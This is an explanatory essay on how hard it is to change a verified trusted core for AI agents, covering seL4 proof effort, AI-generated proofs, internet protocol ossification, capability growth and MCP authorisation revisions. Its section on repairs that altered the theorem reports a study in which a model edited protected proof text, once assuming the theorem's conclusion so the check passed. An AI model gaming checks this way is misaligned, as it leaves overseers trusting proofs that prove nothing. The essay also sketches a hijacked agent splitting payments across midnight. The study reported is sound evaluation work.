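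Before the proof of the C code began in earnest, students using the kernel and developers who had started moving it to another type of processor had found 16 defects. The proof uncovered another 144. Most were typos, misreadings of the specification, or places that a programmer had forgotten to update, but many could crash the kernel or open a security hole. In one case, the hardware returned 0xFF to mean "no interrupt", but a piece of code checked for zero. Similar confusion about blank values later caused outages at Google and Cloudflare.

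### What the proof assumes

In 2009 the researchers assumed that the compiler, the 600 lines of assembler, the 1,200 lines of start-up code, the management of the processor's caches and the hardware itself were all correct. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014), in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, describe what later work added:

- A proof that the compiled program matches the C code, so nobody has to trust the compiler.
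- A proof that the kernel enforces access control, which is what Alhindi's restrictions on agents rely on.
- A proof that a suitably configured kernel stops information from leaking between isolated programs.
- A proof for the optimised code that delivers most messages.
- A proof that a start-up program sets up the other programs and their permissions as the designer specified.
- An upper bound on how long each system call can take, from a separate analysis tool.

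By then the proofs and specifications had grown to 480,000 lines. The proofs still assumed that the assembler, start-up code, cache management and hardware were correct. They applied only to certain ARM processors, and the version for Intel processors had no proof.

Bugs in verified software tend to turn up in the parts the proof doesn't cover. In one project, described on kirancodes.me, ten AI agents wrote and verified a file-compression program. According to jmason.ie's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026), a later test ran the program 105 million times and found no memory errors in the application code but two bugs outside the proofs. One was in the Lean runtime, the supporting software that every Lean program needs. Symbolic Software (2026), a critic of the developers concerned, describes a verified cryptographic library that gave users wrong results because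 of a bug in a lower layer. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about the method but warns that people mean very different things by "formally verified". A company buying a verified core should therefore ask which properties the proof covers and what it assumes.

### The cost of changing a verified kernel

When researchers linked seL4's abstract specification to its executable one, 80% of their effort went into invariants, which are statements that hold before and after every operation. They proved more than 150 invariants, including one that every reference the kernel might use points to an object of the expected type.

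The kernel changed several times during the project, and the paper reports what it cost to repair the proof each time.

| Change | Extent | Time to build | Time to re-prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local optimisations | Small, with no visible effect | Not given | Short, roughly in proportion to the size |
| A system call that combines several existing ones | Small and independent | One day | Under one person-week |
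| Interrupts, page tables and address spaces | Altered 12% of the prototype's code and added 37% | Several person-months | 1.5 to 2 person-years |
| Reply tokens | Under 5% of the code | Not given | About one person-year |

A reply token is a capability token that lets a server answer the program that called it. The kernel creates one when a message arrives and deletes it after a single use. Creating or deleting a token is safe only when many conditions hold, and the original design restricted when either could happen. Reply tokens let both happen in many more places, and the researchers had to prove that the conditions held in each. Where some did not, they had to write special-case proofs or change existing invariants and re-prove them for the whole kernel. The paper puts this extra work at 17% of the original proof effort, which implies that the original effort was about six person-years,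 not the final 20. Relative to the amount of code, reply tokens needed at least five times as much proof work as the larger extension.

The number of changed lines is a poor guide to how much proof a change requires, as a simplified count shows. If a kernel has *m* operations and *n* invariants, its developers must prove that every operation preserves every invariant, which makes *m* × *n* facts. With 50 operations and 150 invariants, there are 7,500. Adding an operation without changing the invariants adds 150 facts to prove. If the developers restate 20 invariants, they must prove 1,000 facts again, even if they change only a few lines of code. A tool can prove many of these facts automatically, so the real difference in effort may be larger or smaller.

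The invoice agent's core would have an invariant that the day's payments never total more than €10,000. An operation that shows staff the current total can't break it, but payments in dollars can. Suppose the core has paid €5,500 and $5,000 when a dollar is worth €0.90, for a total of €10,000. If the dollar rises to €0.92 that afternoon, the total becomes €10,100 without any new payment. The company would have to restate the invariant, perhaps by fixing each payment's value in euros when the core sends it, and then re-prove it for every operation that affects the total.

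If a small change requires a year of proof work, a company may drop the change or run the new version without a proof. Proof work alone can therefore keep a core from changing, even if no other system depends on its present form. This has not happened to seL4. Klein and colleagues report that its developers kept the proof up to date through almost a decade of changes. But the proof can lag years behind the code, and the configuration that Alhindi's agents used still lacks one. A proof also removes one common reason for changing a core, because the verified code should need no more bug fixes.

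### AI-written proofs

Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that writing proofs is one of the best uses for a language model because its errors do no harm. A proof checker rejects any invalid proof, and the model tries again. The checker is itself a trusted core, small enough for developers to verify, and the AI that writes the proofs stays outside it.

Early results on seL4 were modest. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues trained a model small enough for a company to run on its own machines (*Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification*, 2026). Their system, AutoReal, proved 341 of 660 seL4 theorems, or 52%. The best earlier result was 27%, on a different selection of theorems. AutoReal proved 72% of theorems in one category but only 28% of those about the link to the C code.

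These figures somewhat overstate the system's ability. It had up to 256 attempts at each theorem, and with five attempts its success rate was 37%. Zhang and colleagues also gave the model the definitions and earlier results that the human proof had used, so it did not have to search the project for them. The 341 successful proofs contained 670 steps, about two each, so most of the theorems it proved were probably easy.

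Much of the work is finding relevant material, because seL4 has more than 100,000 lemmas and theorems. *PROMISE* (Ahn, Yeo and colleagues, 2026) treats a proof as a series of states, each listing what remains to be shown. It looks for earlier proofs in which the state changed in a similar way and adapts those steps to the new theorem. It beat earlier systems by up to 26 percentage points. The paper reports this as a relative gain of 186%, which implies a rise from about 14% to 40%. The test included models as old as GPT-3.5 Turbo, so the results are better evidence of the search method's value than of what AI can now prove.

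Current models can do far more. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude, working largely on its own, wrote a complete computer-checked proof of the theorem in 11 days. The proof has 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems. The intermediate theorems are relevant to the effort of changing a core because reply tokens required new statements as well as new proofs of old ones. A kernel's invariants are a different kind of mathematics, but people are no longer the only ones who can find useful intermediate statements.

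### Repairs that altered the theorem

A proof checker can verify that a proof is valid, but not that it proves what the developer asked for. In *CAPRI*, Woodcock, Leite and colleagues (2026) measured how often a model exploits this gap when repairing a broken proof. They gave GPT-5.6 Sol 12 failed proofs written for Isabelle, the system used for the main seL4 proof. They tested each proof three times with each of five ways of working with the model, for 180 runs.

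In each task, a contract marked the only text that the model was allowed to change. A repair counted as valid if it passed two independent checks:

accept = (Isabelle accepts the new files) and (all protected text is unchanged, byte for byte).

The contract also banned commands that let a developer skip a proof.

Isabelle accepted 144 repairs, six of which had altered protected text. In one, the model added the theorem's conclusion to its assumptions, which made the theorem trivially true. In the other five, it deleted text next to the proof. Isabelle correctly accepted all six, since the altered files contained no invalid proof.

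All six contract violations came from setups in which the model could edit the whole file and try again after a failure. In one of these setups, the model made 31 valid repairs in 36 runs and broke the contract three times. When it could return only the text of the proof, it made 29 valid repairs and never broke the contract. Most of the protection therefore came with almost no loss of valid repairs. The 4% rate may not apply elsewhere, because all six violations came from two tasks and the researchers took the proofs from their own projects.

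An AI that can edit only the proof can't make a change like reply tokens, which requires new invariants. But a company could protect just the specification and the final theorem, and let the AI rewrite the invariants. A bad invariant would do no harm, because the final proof would fail. The AI must not be able to add assumptions, though, or it could assume the theorem's conclusion instead of proving it.

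### Proofs for software already in use

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with Theorem, a verification company, in which Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The work started from fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether it crashes. Claude turned each test's expected result into a theorem about all inputs up to a certain size. The proofs are 180 million lines long, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the work took a few weeks.

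The theorems cover 239 entry points, about two per library. Each states that for any input under 64 megabytes, the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a check the programmer wrote into the code). They apply to programs that do one thing at a time on a RISC-V processor, with a fixed amount of memory and a simplified model of Linux. Some apply only to code Claude had first patched. The rest of each library may still have bugs, and so may the verified part, because a program can exit normally with the wrong answer. For example, a decompression library could return the wrong file every time and still satisfy its theorem, unless an assertion caught the error.

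Few servers use RISC-V processors. Most, like most PCs, use x86, whose instructions are harder to model. In *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, Leip (2026) reports a proof about a complete Linux program on x86.

A Google DeepMind project went beyond ruling out crashes and proved security properties of the code that the messaging app Signal uses to encrypt messages (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026, *AlphaProof Code*). One is forward secrecy, which means an attacker who steals today's keys still can't read earlier messages. AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which nobody has to read because a checker compares them with a specification that people have approved. But people have to trust about 26,000 lines of specifications and descriptions of the processor, about three times as much text as seL4's C code. Developers can reuse the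 processor description for other programs, so the next proof should add less text that people have to trust.

These projects proved existing code correct, so they don't show how much work it takes to re-prove a core after a change. It probably takes far less than it used to. If an AI can produce millions of lines of proof in weeks, a year of proof work is a much weaker reason to leave a core alone than it was in 2009. Most of the remaining work is checking that the new specification is right.

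### A specification that says what people want

The 2009 paper acknowledges that its result could be described cynically as a proof that the code has exactly the same bugs as the specification. It says the specification is easier to check, though, because it is a third of the length of the C code in the same notation and uses simpler concepts. Proofs of broader properties, such as access control, also help because those properties are closer to what people want from a kernel.

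Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the hard part becomes choosing the specification, the model of the system and the assumptions. They work for a company that sells help with this, but the invoice agent's core supports their argument. Suppose its specification requires only that the core never pay an unapproved account or exceed a limit. A core that refuses every payment meets that requirement, so the company using the agent adds a rule that the core must pay every request that passes the checks. A core that pays the same invoice twice meets both rules, so the company adds a third about invoice numbers.

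The limit of €10,000 a day still has a gap. If "day" means a calendar day, a hijacked agent could pay five invoices of €2,000 at 23:59 and five more at 00:01. The company would lose €20,000 in two minutes, and the proof would still be valid. The staff may have meant any period of 24 hours, but no proof checker can find that mistake, because the code matches the specification. An AI could help by searching for surprising cases that the specification allows, such as payments on either side of midnight, but the staff would still have to decide whether to allow them.

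## How internet protocols became hard to change, and the remedies

Even if AI makes a core easy to re-prove, its owner may be unable to change it because other people's software depends on how it works now. Engineers who maintain the internet's protocols have faced this problem for decades. A protocol is a set of rules for the messages that computers exchange, and no single organisation controls all the machines that follow it.

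### How a protocol ossifies

Most protocols leave room for additions. For example, a message may carry a list of options, and the rules require receivers to ignore any they don't recognise. But everyone might send the same four options for ten years.

1. A company builds a firewall and tests it on the traffic of the day. By mistake, the firewall discards any message with a fifth option.
2. Thousands of networks install it. Nobody notices the mistake, because nobody sends a fifth option.
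3. The protocol's designers introduce a fifth option, as the rules have always allowed.
4. Messages with the new option disappear on those networks. Users see that the new browser fails where the old one worked, so its developers remove the option.

The firewall is a middlebox, a device that sits between the two ends of a connection and inspects or alters the traffic. Sullivan explains in *Why TLS 1.3 isn't in browsers yet* that programmers get no warning of such mistakes, because the mistakes only break a version that doesn't exist yet. The engineer Adam Langley compares an unused extension mechanism to a door hinge that rusts shut.

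### TCP options on 142 networks

TCP is the protocol that numbers the pieces of a data stream and resends any that get lost. To use a new TCP feature, a client adds an option to its first packet, and the server confirms by putting an option in its reply. If the confirmation is missing, both should use ordinary TCP.

*Is it Still Possible to Extend TCP?* (Honda, Nishida and colleagues, 2011) tested whether new options could still be added to TCP. Volunteers on 142 networks in 24 countries ran a program that sent an unfamiliar option to a server with no middlebox in front of it. They repeated the test on three ports, the numbers that indicate which service a connection is for.

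| Port | Networks tested | Networks that removed the option |
|---|---|---|
| 80 (ordinary web traffic) | 142 | 20 (14%) |
| 443 (encrypted web traffic) | 142 | 9 (6%) |
| 34343 (no assigned use) | 135 | 6 (4%) |

No connection failed because of the option. On port 80, 16 of the 20 removals came from proxies, which answer the client themselves and open a second connection to the server. Removals by proxies are the hardest to fix, because a proxy has to support a new feature before it can pass it on. Eight of the 20 mobile networks removed the option on port 80, but none of the 49 home networks did.

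Other changes to TCP were riskier. Some features need an option that refers to a piece of data by its number. Some firewalls replace these numbers with random ones, because many older computers chose predictable starting numbers, which helped attackers forge packets. On port 80, 18% of networks changed the numbers in at least one direction. Some of those networks let the new option through unchanged, so any number inside it would have been wrong.

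In another test, the client acknowledged data that had not yet passed through the middlebox, which can happen when one connection uses two routes. 24% of networks interfered even on the port with no assigned use.

Honda and colleagues concluded that engineers could still extend TCP if both ends agreed on the feature at the start and could still communicate without it. Multipath TCP, which spreads a connection over several routes, meets that condition, but TCP Fast Open, which lets a client send data sooner, did not. Thomson and Pauly report that the very few routes that failed to handle TCP Fast Open were enough to prevent its deployment.

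The percentages are only a rough guide to the internet of 2011, because the volunteers came mainly from research projects and the group that writes internet standards, and 41 of the networks were in Japan.

### TLS 1.3 and its disguise

TLS is the protocol that encrypts web traffic. Until version 1.3, a client sent the highest version number it supported, and the server replied with the highest one they both supported. TLS is based on an older protocol, SSL 3.0, so TLS 1.2 is numbered 3.3 in these messages. A server that supports only TLS 1.2 should answer an offer of 3.4 with 3.3.

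When browsers introduced TLS 1.2, some older servers disconnected instead of agreeing on an older version. Browsers responded by retrying with older versions, down to SSL 3.0. Anyone on the network path could then fake connection failures to make a browser use SSL 3.0, and in October 2014 Bodo Möller published POODLE, an attack that reveals data encrypted with SSL 3.0. Firefox stopped these retries in 2015 and Chrome in 2016, after most of the affected websites had fixed their servers.

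The same fault returned with TLS 1.3. In many measurements, more than 3% of servers disconnected when a client offered version 3.4, the number that stands for TLS 1.3 in the protocol's messages. The designers changed the client's first message so that its version field is set to TLS 1.2 and the versions the client supports are listed in an extension, which older servers ignore.

This worked with most servers but not with the middleboxes. In February 2017, Chrome and Firefox turned on TLS 1.3 for some of their users. According to Sullivan, Firefox reached Cloudflare 97.8% of the time with TLS 1.2 and 96.1% with TLS 1.3, while Chrome reached Gmail 98.3% of the time with TLS 1.2 and 92.3% with TLS 1.3. *Update on TLS 1.3 Middlebox Issues* (Rescorla, 2017) reported that by October, the additional failure rate with TLS 1.3 ranged from almost zero at Facebook to about 1.5% for Firefox and 3.4%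 for Chrome. The three companies used different methods and had different users, which probably explains some of the spread.

TLS 1.3 dropped several fields it no longer needed, but some middleboxes blocked connections without them. Kyle Nekritz of Facebook suggested making TLS 1.3 look like TLS 1.2. This compatibility mode restores a 32-byte session ID and a message that used to announce the switch to encryption. *Prohibit TLS 1.3 middlebox compatibility mode*, a proposal to keep the mode out of a newer protocol, says that neither has any meaning in TLS 1.3.

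*Preliminary data on Firefox TLS 1.3 Middlebox experiment* (Rescorla, 2017) reports the clearest test of the disguise. About 160,000 copies of Firefox tried to reach Gmail five times with each version, in random order, and a version was counted as failing only if all five attempts failed. The failure rate was 1.6% with TLS 1.2, about 3% with plain TLS 1.3 and 1.6% with the disguise. *More compatibility measurement results* (Rescorla, 2017) reports a smaller test with a later draft and Facebook's servers, where the rates were 4.8%, 5.0% and 4.8%, too close to distinguish.

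Some products failed even with the disguise. Benjamin (2017), in *Additional TLS 1.3 results from Chrome*, traced one fault to the settings web pages of some Canon printers. The printers' encryption library had used extension number 40 for an experiment, but TLS 1.3 used that number for something else. A Cisco firewall that decrypted traffic for inspection forwarded extensions it didn't understand, so servers received offers of TLS 1.3 that the firewall could not support. This was nearly the opposite of the fault in the ten-year example.

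Inspection products also delayed a security improvement. Chromium, the project behind Chrome, at first applied TLS 1.3's protection against forced downgrades only to websites with publicly trusted certificates, to avoid breaking those products.

Once the disguise was in place, TLS 1.3 spread quickly. The IETF, which publishes internet standards, says people used it more in the five months after publication than they had used its predecessor in five years. By August 2019, it accounted for 30% of Chrome's connections and 27% of Firefox's. But Rescorla's (2026) revision of the standard still has a section on the disguise.

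### Use keeps an extension mechanism working

Thomson and Pauly mainly argue that an extension mechanism stays usable only if people keep using it. Careful design is not enough, because programmers implement a mechanism correctly when their product fails without it.

| Protocol | Extension mechanism | How much people used it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email and HTTP (web pages) | New header fields | Constantly | New fields cause little trouble |
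| DNS (looks up internet addresses) | New types of record | Rarely | New types were unusable for years, so designers put new data in text records |
| TLS | New kinds of server name | Never, beyond the first kind | Engineers gave up on adding any |
| SNMP (manages network equipment) | New version numbers | A few times | New versions worked |

Email software must read a message's header fields to deliver it, and it often meets fields it doesn't know. HTTP's header fields are poorly designed, and engineers have been trying to improve their syntax, but new fields still work. TLS's old version negotiation failed twice, even though its design was simple and sound on paper. The contrast between HTTP and TLS is the best evidence that using an extension mechanism does more to keep it working than designing it well.

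The evidence is a set of chosen examples rather than a measurement across many protocols. Causation could also run partly the other way, because people add more extensions where extensions already work. Thomson and Pauly mention SNMP as an exception. Its first version required programs to discard any message with an unfamiliar version number, and they did. A rule that simple may keep working even if it is rarely used.

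Engineers can sometimes repair a mechanism that has stopped working. When some DNS servers failed to handle EDNS, an extension to DNS, engineers programmed other servers to retry without it, which kept the faulty ones in service. In 2019, operators agreed to remove this workaround on the same day. By then most servers relied on EDNS, so only a small number became unreachable for most users. Thomson and Pauly call the coordination this required enormous.

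### Greasing

Langley advises protocol designers to "have one joint and keep it well oiled". If nobody has a real extension to send, clients can send meaningless ones, a technique called greasing. Benjamin (2020), in *Applying Generate Random Extensions And Sustain Extensibility (GREASE) to TLS Extensibility*, reserves 16 numbers for this purpose:

*g* = 2570 + 4112*n*, for *n* = 0, 1, …, 15.

In hexadecimal, these numbers are 0A0A, 1A1A and so on up to FAFA. A client picks one at random and adds it to the extensions, encryption methods or versions it offers. A correct server ignores the number and chooses something else. A faulty server fails as soon as its developers try it with a greasing browser, so they can fix the fault before it spreads.

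Clients should not retry without the grease after a failure, because the retry would hide the fault. Too much randomness can also hide the fault. Suppose a server fails only when the grease comes first in a list, and the browser picks one of four positions at random each time it tries to connect. A quarter of first attempts fail, but if the browser automatically retries once, the user sees a failure only one time in 16. A browser that uses the same position for a whole release tests fewer cases, but it fails every time if that position triggers the fault.

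The current advice is in a July 2026 draft for the Internet Architecture Board, a committee that oversees the internet's technical design. *Considerations For Maintaining Protocols Using Grease and Variability* (Pardue, Pauly and Thaler, 2026) recommends greasing a protocol from the start, because developers who add grease to an old system risk being blamed for every fault it exposes. It also advises that clients send grease often enough for failures to stand out from ordinary errors, but not so regularly that programmers write special code for it.

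Pardue and colleagues give an example of how such special code defeats the purpose of greasing. A protocol defines the values 1 to 4 and reserves 13 and 42 as grease. In one situation, only 1 and 2 are valid, and 3 and 4 are errors.

| What the program does | Value 13 (grease) | Value 5 (a future extension) |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts 1 and 2, rejects the rest | Rejects it | Rejects it |
| Accepts 1 and 2, ignores 13 and 42, rejects the rest | Ignores it | Rejects it |
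| Accepts 1 and 2, rejects 3 and 4, ignores the rest | Ignores it | Ignores it |

The second program passes every greasing test but will still block the next extension. Greasing would not have revealed the fault in the Canon printers either, because they failed only on the number 40.

A middlebox that removes every unknown option also goes undetected, because the connection still works. Pardue and colleagues suggest that both ends record and report missing grease, so that customers can put pressure on the manufacturer. They don't recommend giving worse service to clients that send no grease.

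Greasing also tests only values, but programmers can come to depend on other patterns. The first message of a TLS connection used to fit in one packet. New encryption keys that resist quantum computers are larger, so the message now needs at least two packets, and many servers and middleboxes could not handle that. The draft suggests varying such patterns on purpose, for instance by sometimes splitting a message that would fit in one packet. This makes software more complicated and can slow connections, so it may suit only a fraction of traffic.

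### QUIC hides most of its header

Middleboxes cannot depend on what they cannot read. QUIC is a newer protocol that does TCP's job for part of the web and encrypts most of the information that TCP leaves visible, including the packet numbers. Duke, in *QUIC Version 2*, works through an example in hexadecimal:

1. The sender encrypts the packet's contents.
2. It takes 16 bytes of the encrypted contents and encrypts them again with a separate key. The first five bytes of the result, 94a0c95e80, are called the mask.
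3. It uses the last four bytes of the mask to hide the packet number, flipping each bit of the number where the mask has a 1.
4. It uses the first byte of the mask to hide four bits of the packet's first byte in the same way.

If ⊕ stands for this flipping, packet number 2 becomes

00000002 ⊕ a0c95e80 = a0c95e82.

The receiver has the same keys, so it can work out the mask and flip the bits back. The next packet has different contents and therefore a different mask, so a device on the route can't see the packet numbers increase. The device also can't rewrite them, as some firewalls rewrite TCP sequence numbers, because the receiver would detect the change.

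The packets that open a connection are an exception. Their keys come from a number published in the standard and an identifier in the packet itself, so any device can work out the keys and read the contents. Devices can also see the size and timing of every packet.

APNIC's *TCP path brokenness and transport layer evolution* (2020) estimates that encryption of this kind would solve a significant part of the problem. Encryption cannot fix faulty servers, because they have the keys, and Thomson and Pauly say that such authorised participants cause most of the failures. It also shuts out useful middleboxes. Network operators installed many of them to speed up traffic or block attacks, and those that rely on reading TCP's numbers can't do these jobs for QUIC.

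### What QUIC promises never to change

Some devices need to read part of a QUIC packet, for example to send it to the right server in a large data centre. Thomson (2021), in *Version-Independent Properties of QUIC*, lists the few features that every version must keep:

- The first bit indicates whether the packet has a long or a short header.
- A long header contains a four-byte version number and two connection identifiers, each preceded by its length.
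- A short header contains the receiver's connection identifier straight after the first byte.
- A computer that doesn't support a version can reply with a packet whose version number is zero, followed by a list of the versions it does support.

In Duke's example, the opening packet is 1,200 bytes long, and the promises cover only one bit of the first byte and the 14 bytes after it. Everything else may change. The IETF standard also lists 17 assumptions that someone might wrongly make after studying version 1, such as that the client always sends first or that packet numbers always go up by one.

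Manufacturers can still rely on features that a written promise doesn't cover. In version 1 of QUIC, the second bit of every packet is 1, which gives firewalls an easy but unreliable way to recognise the protocol. An extension now lets the two ends of a connection agree to use either 0 or 1, so that firewalls have to tolerate both.

Version 2 of QUIC exists mainly so that people can practise changing versions, and it gives applications nothing new. Its version number is 0x6b3343cf instead of 2, which should discourage people from assuming that versions count upwards. It also reorders the codes for packet types and changes the published number used to derive the initial encryption keys. A firewall written only for version 1 can't interpret version 2 packets correctly.

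How much practice version 2 provides depends on how connections start. A client often doesn't know whether a server supports version 2, and a wrong guess requires an extra exchange of messages. *Compatible Version Negotiation for QUIC*, by Schinazi and Rescorla, describes how the client can avoid this by starting in version 1 and letting the server switch. But many firewalls examine only the first packet, which would still look like version 1, so a firewall that blocks version 2 could go unnoticed for years.

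### IP, a core that stayed the same

The internet also provides the best argument for a core that hardly changes. IP is the protocol that carries packets from one network to another, and routers were designed to read only the IP header. People could therefore invent new applications without asking network operators, and operators could build mobile and Wi-Fi networks without asking application developers. Honda and colleagues credit this generality with allowing uses that IP's designers could never have foreseen. The hourglass theorem describes this kind of reach.

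But IP also became hard to change in the places its designers had set aside for change. By 2011, its options had been unusable for 20 years, because routers handle packets that contain them on a slower path. IP's designers also reserved a block of addresses for unspecified future use. Engineers later assigned half of it to multicast, which sends one packet to many receivers. Nobody has managed to use the other half, which contains 2²⁸ addresses, or about 268 million.

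The difficulty of changing IP became a problem when addresses ran short. IPv4, the widespread version, has 32-bit addresses, so there are only about 4.3 billion of them. IPv6 has far more, but a device that supports only IPv4 can't read its longer addresses. A browser and a website can agree between themselves to use TLS 1.3, but two computers can use IPv6 only if every network on the route supports it too.

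IP packets begin with a version number, which was meant to make it easier to introduce a new version such as IPv6. On Ethernet, the usual technology for local networks, this number proved useless, partly because existing equipment made its own assumptions about the packets. Engineers instead gave IPv6 a new value in the Ethernet field that indicates what kind of data follows. Thomson and Pauly point out that this field already had many values in everyday use, so equipment could cope with another.

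IPv6 dates from the 1990s, yet in 2026 Pardue and colleagues still describe clients that have to choose between a server's IPv4 and IPv6 addresses. Running both versions for decades is a large part of the burden of replacing IP. IPv6 may also be getting harder to change. It allows extra headers in varying orders, but if most senders use the same order, middleboxes can come to depend on that order.

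Because IP was so hard to change, operators also worked around the shortage by installing devices that let many computers share one IPv4 address. These devices have to read past the IP header to tell the computers' connections apart, so they are among the middleboxes that make TCP hard to extend.

Applications benefited because packets in the original format kept working, which would have been possible even if IP's options and reserved addresses had stayed usable. QUIC's designers tried to provide that stability while keeping the protocol changeable, by promising to keep a few features permanently and practising changes to the rest. This helps only if the permanent features are the right ones. IPv4's worst mistake was making its addresses too short, and because every router has to read them, neither greasing nor encryption could have made that easy to correct.

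## How often an AI system's core would have to change

QUIC's designers had decades of experience with TCP when they chose which features to keep permanently, but designers of a core for AI agents have to choose while the agents are still changing quickly.

### The pace of change

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, tracks their progress with a measure called the time horizon. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time, where length means how long a skilled person would need. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that this measures how difficult a task is, not how long a model can work unattended. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the time horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months. If a company reviews its core every *t* months, the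 horizon grows between reviews by a factor of

2^(*t*/3.6).

For a yearly review, that is 2^(12/3.6) = 2^3.33, or about 10. The last column uses seven months, METR's estimate from March 2025.

| Time between reviews | Growth if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months | Growth if it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.8 times | 1.3 times |
| 6 months | 3.2 times | 1.8 times |
| 1 year | 10 times | 3.3 times |
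| 2 years | 102 times | 11 times |

The doubling time seems fairly reliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to do each task, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. If the 3.6-month estimate were off by 10%, the time horizon would grow by a factor of 8 to 13 each year. But equal multiples don't represent equal progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) finds that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

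Benchmarks may also overstate what models can do at work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares an extrapolation of METR's measure with data from inside OpenAI and Google. The extrapolation gives a horizon of 26.7 hours at an 80% success rate. That is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, which implies horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes on the companies' real work. Naam adds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolation predicts.

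However, AI may be speeding up its own development. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises a METR study of Anthropic, which found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders can't fully check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, as METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

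None of these figures measures how often a core has to change. The invoice agent's core compares €1,800 with a limit of €2,000 in the same way whether the model has a one-hour horizon or a ten-hour one. Growth in capability matters when the core depends on an assumption about the agent. For example, the 70-minute hold on payments depends on staff being able to read the whole queue every hour, which they may not manage if a stronger agent sends ten times as many requests. The company can fix that by changing the policy. But if an agent learns to negotiate purchases, it could sign a €50,000 contract without sending a payment, and the core would need a new kind of check.

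### Four revisions of an agent permission system

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard way to connect AI applications to tools and data. Developers download its main software kits almost half a billion times a month. MCP is much larger than a trusted core, and it makes authorisation optional. But its authorisation rules govern the way many real agents get access to tools, so its revisions are a useful record of how often such an interface has changed.

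The first version, from November 2024, had no authorisation framework. The next revision added one based on OAuth, a standard that lets people give a program limited access to an account without sharing their password. An authorisation server asks the user for permission and issues an access token, a temporary credential that the program shows to the tool's server.

| Revision | Main changes to authorisation | Problem they addressed |
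|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | First rules, based on OAuth | No common rules |
| June 2025 | Tools can use a separate authorisation server, and clients must state which server an access token is for | Tool developers had to issue their own tokens, and malicious servers could obtain tokens meant for others |
| November 2025 | Clients can identify themselves with a web address | Automatic registration was hard to run safely |
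| July 2026 | Clients must check which authorisation server replied, and cannot reuse credentials with another | An attacker could make a client confuse two authorisation servers |

A week after the March rules appeared, Aaron Parecki, an identity specialist who later helped revise them, pointed out a mistake. The rules told clients to look for the authorisation server at the tool server's own address, which in practice forced one server to do both jobs (Parecki, 2025, *Let's fix OAuth in MCP*). Parecki proposed that the tool server publish a file naming its authorisation server, and Model Context Protocol (2025) lists that change in June.

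Registration took longer to fix. The March rules encouraged servers to let unfamiliar clients register themselves automatically, because nobody could register every client with every tool by hand. Parecki (2025) describes the problems this caused in *Client Registration and Enterprise Management in the November 2025 MCP Authorization Spec*. Anyone could use the registration service, so operators had to guard it against abuse. Some clients registered again at every login, and the list kept growing. If an operator deleted an old entry, the client received no notice, and its user could be locked out. Under the new method, a client gives the address of a web page it controls, and the server reads the client's details there. The July 2026 revision deprecated automatic registration, so it still works but developers should stop adopting it.

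The July revision also broke existing software. Clients used to open a session and send every request to the copy of the server that held it. The new version has no sessions, so any copy can answer any request, but developers who relied on session numbers have to rewrite their code. According to Model Context Protocol (2026), the project also redesigned an experimental feature for long-running tasks and moved it out of the protocol's core after eight months, so anyone who adopted it has to migrate. Another feature, which let clients send several requests together, lasted from March to June 2025.

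Before July, the project had no formal policy on removing features and could make breaking changes without warning, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. It now promises at least 12 months between deprecating a feature and removing it. New features can start as optional extensions, which resembles keeping new capabilities outside a trusted core.

The gaps between these four revisions grew from 84 days to 160 and then 245. *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (Delimarsky and Soria Parra, 2026) describes a plan for two releases a year. Authorisation will probably keep changing, since *The New MCP Roadmap* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) lists agent identity and security among the priorities.

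The problems in the table came from design mistakes and from large numbers of clients and servers, not from models becoming more capable. The designers took several of their fixes from existing OAuth standards. This suggests that a new core would need several changes in its first two years even if AI stopped improving, but that a company could avoid some of them by starting with a mechanism others have used for years. A private core with one owner and forty tools should also be easier to get right than a public protocol.

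### The case for freezing the core

Developers can rely on a core that rarely changes, and the company's staff can learn exactly what it will refuse. The staff also have fewer changes to inspect. Suppose each change has a 1% chance of introducing a serious fault that reviewers miss. With a change every week, the chance of at least one such fault in a year is 1 − 0.99⁵², or 41%. With two changes a year, it is 2%. The real difference is probably smaller, because each of the two changes may be larger and riskier than a weekly one.

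Freezing also protects against gradual weakening. If the staff raise the €2,000 payment limit by 10% every quarter, no single increase looks alarming, but after five years the limit is over €13,000. The company could build a fixed ceiling of €5,000 into the core and let staff adjust the limit freely below it. Reviewers could also compare each new limit with the original instead of the previous one.

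Anthropic's safety policy shows that a company can withdraw a restriction it placed on itself. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the original 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy set out levels of AI capability and the safeguards each level required. Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put the safeguards in place in time. It dropped that commitment in version 3.0, in February 2026.

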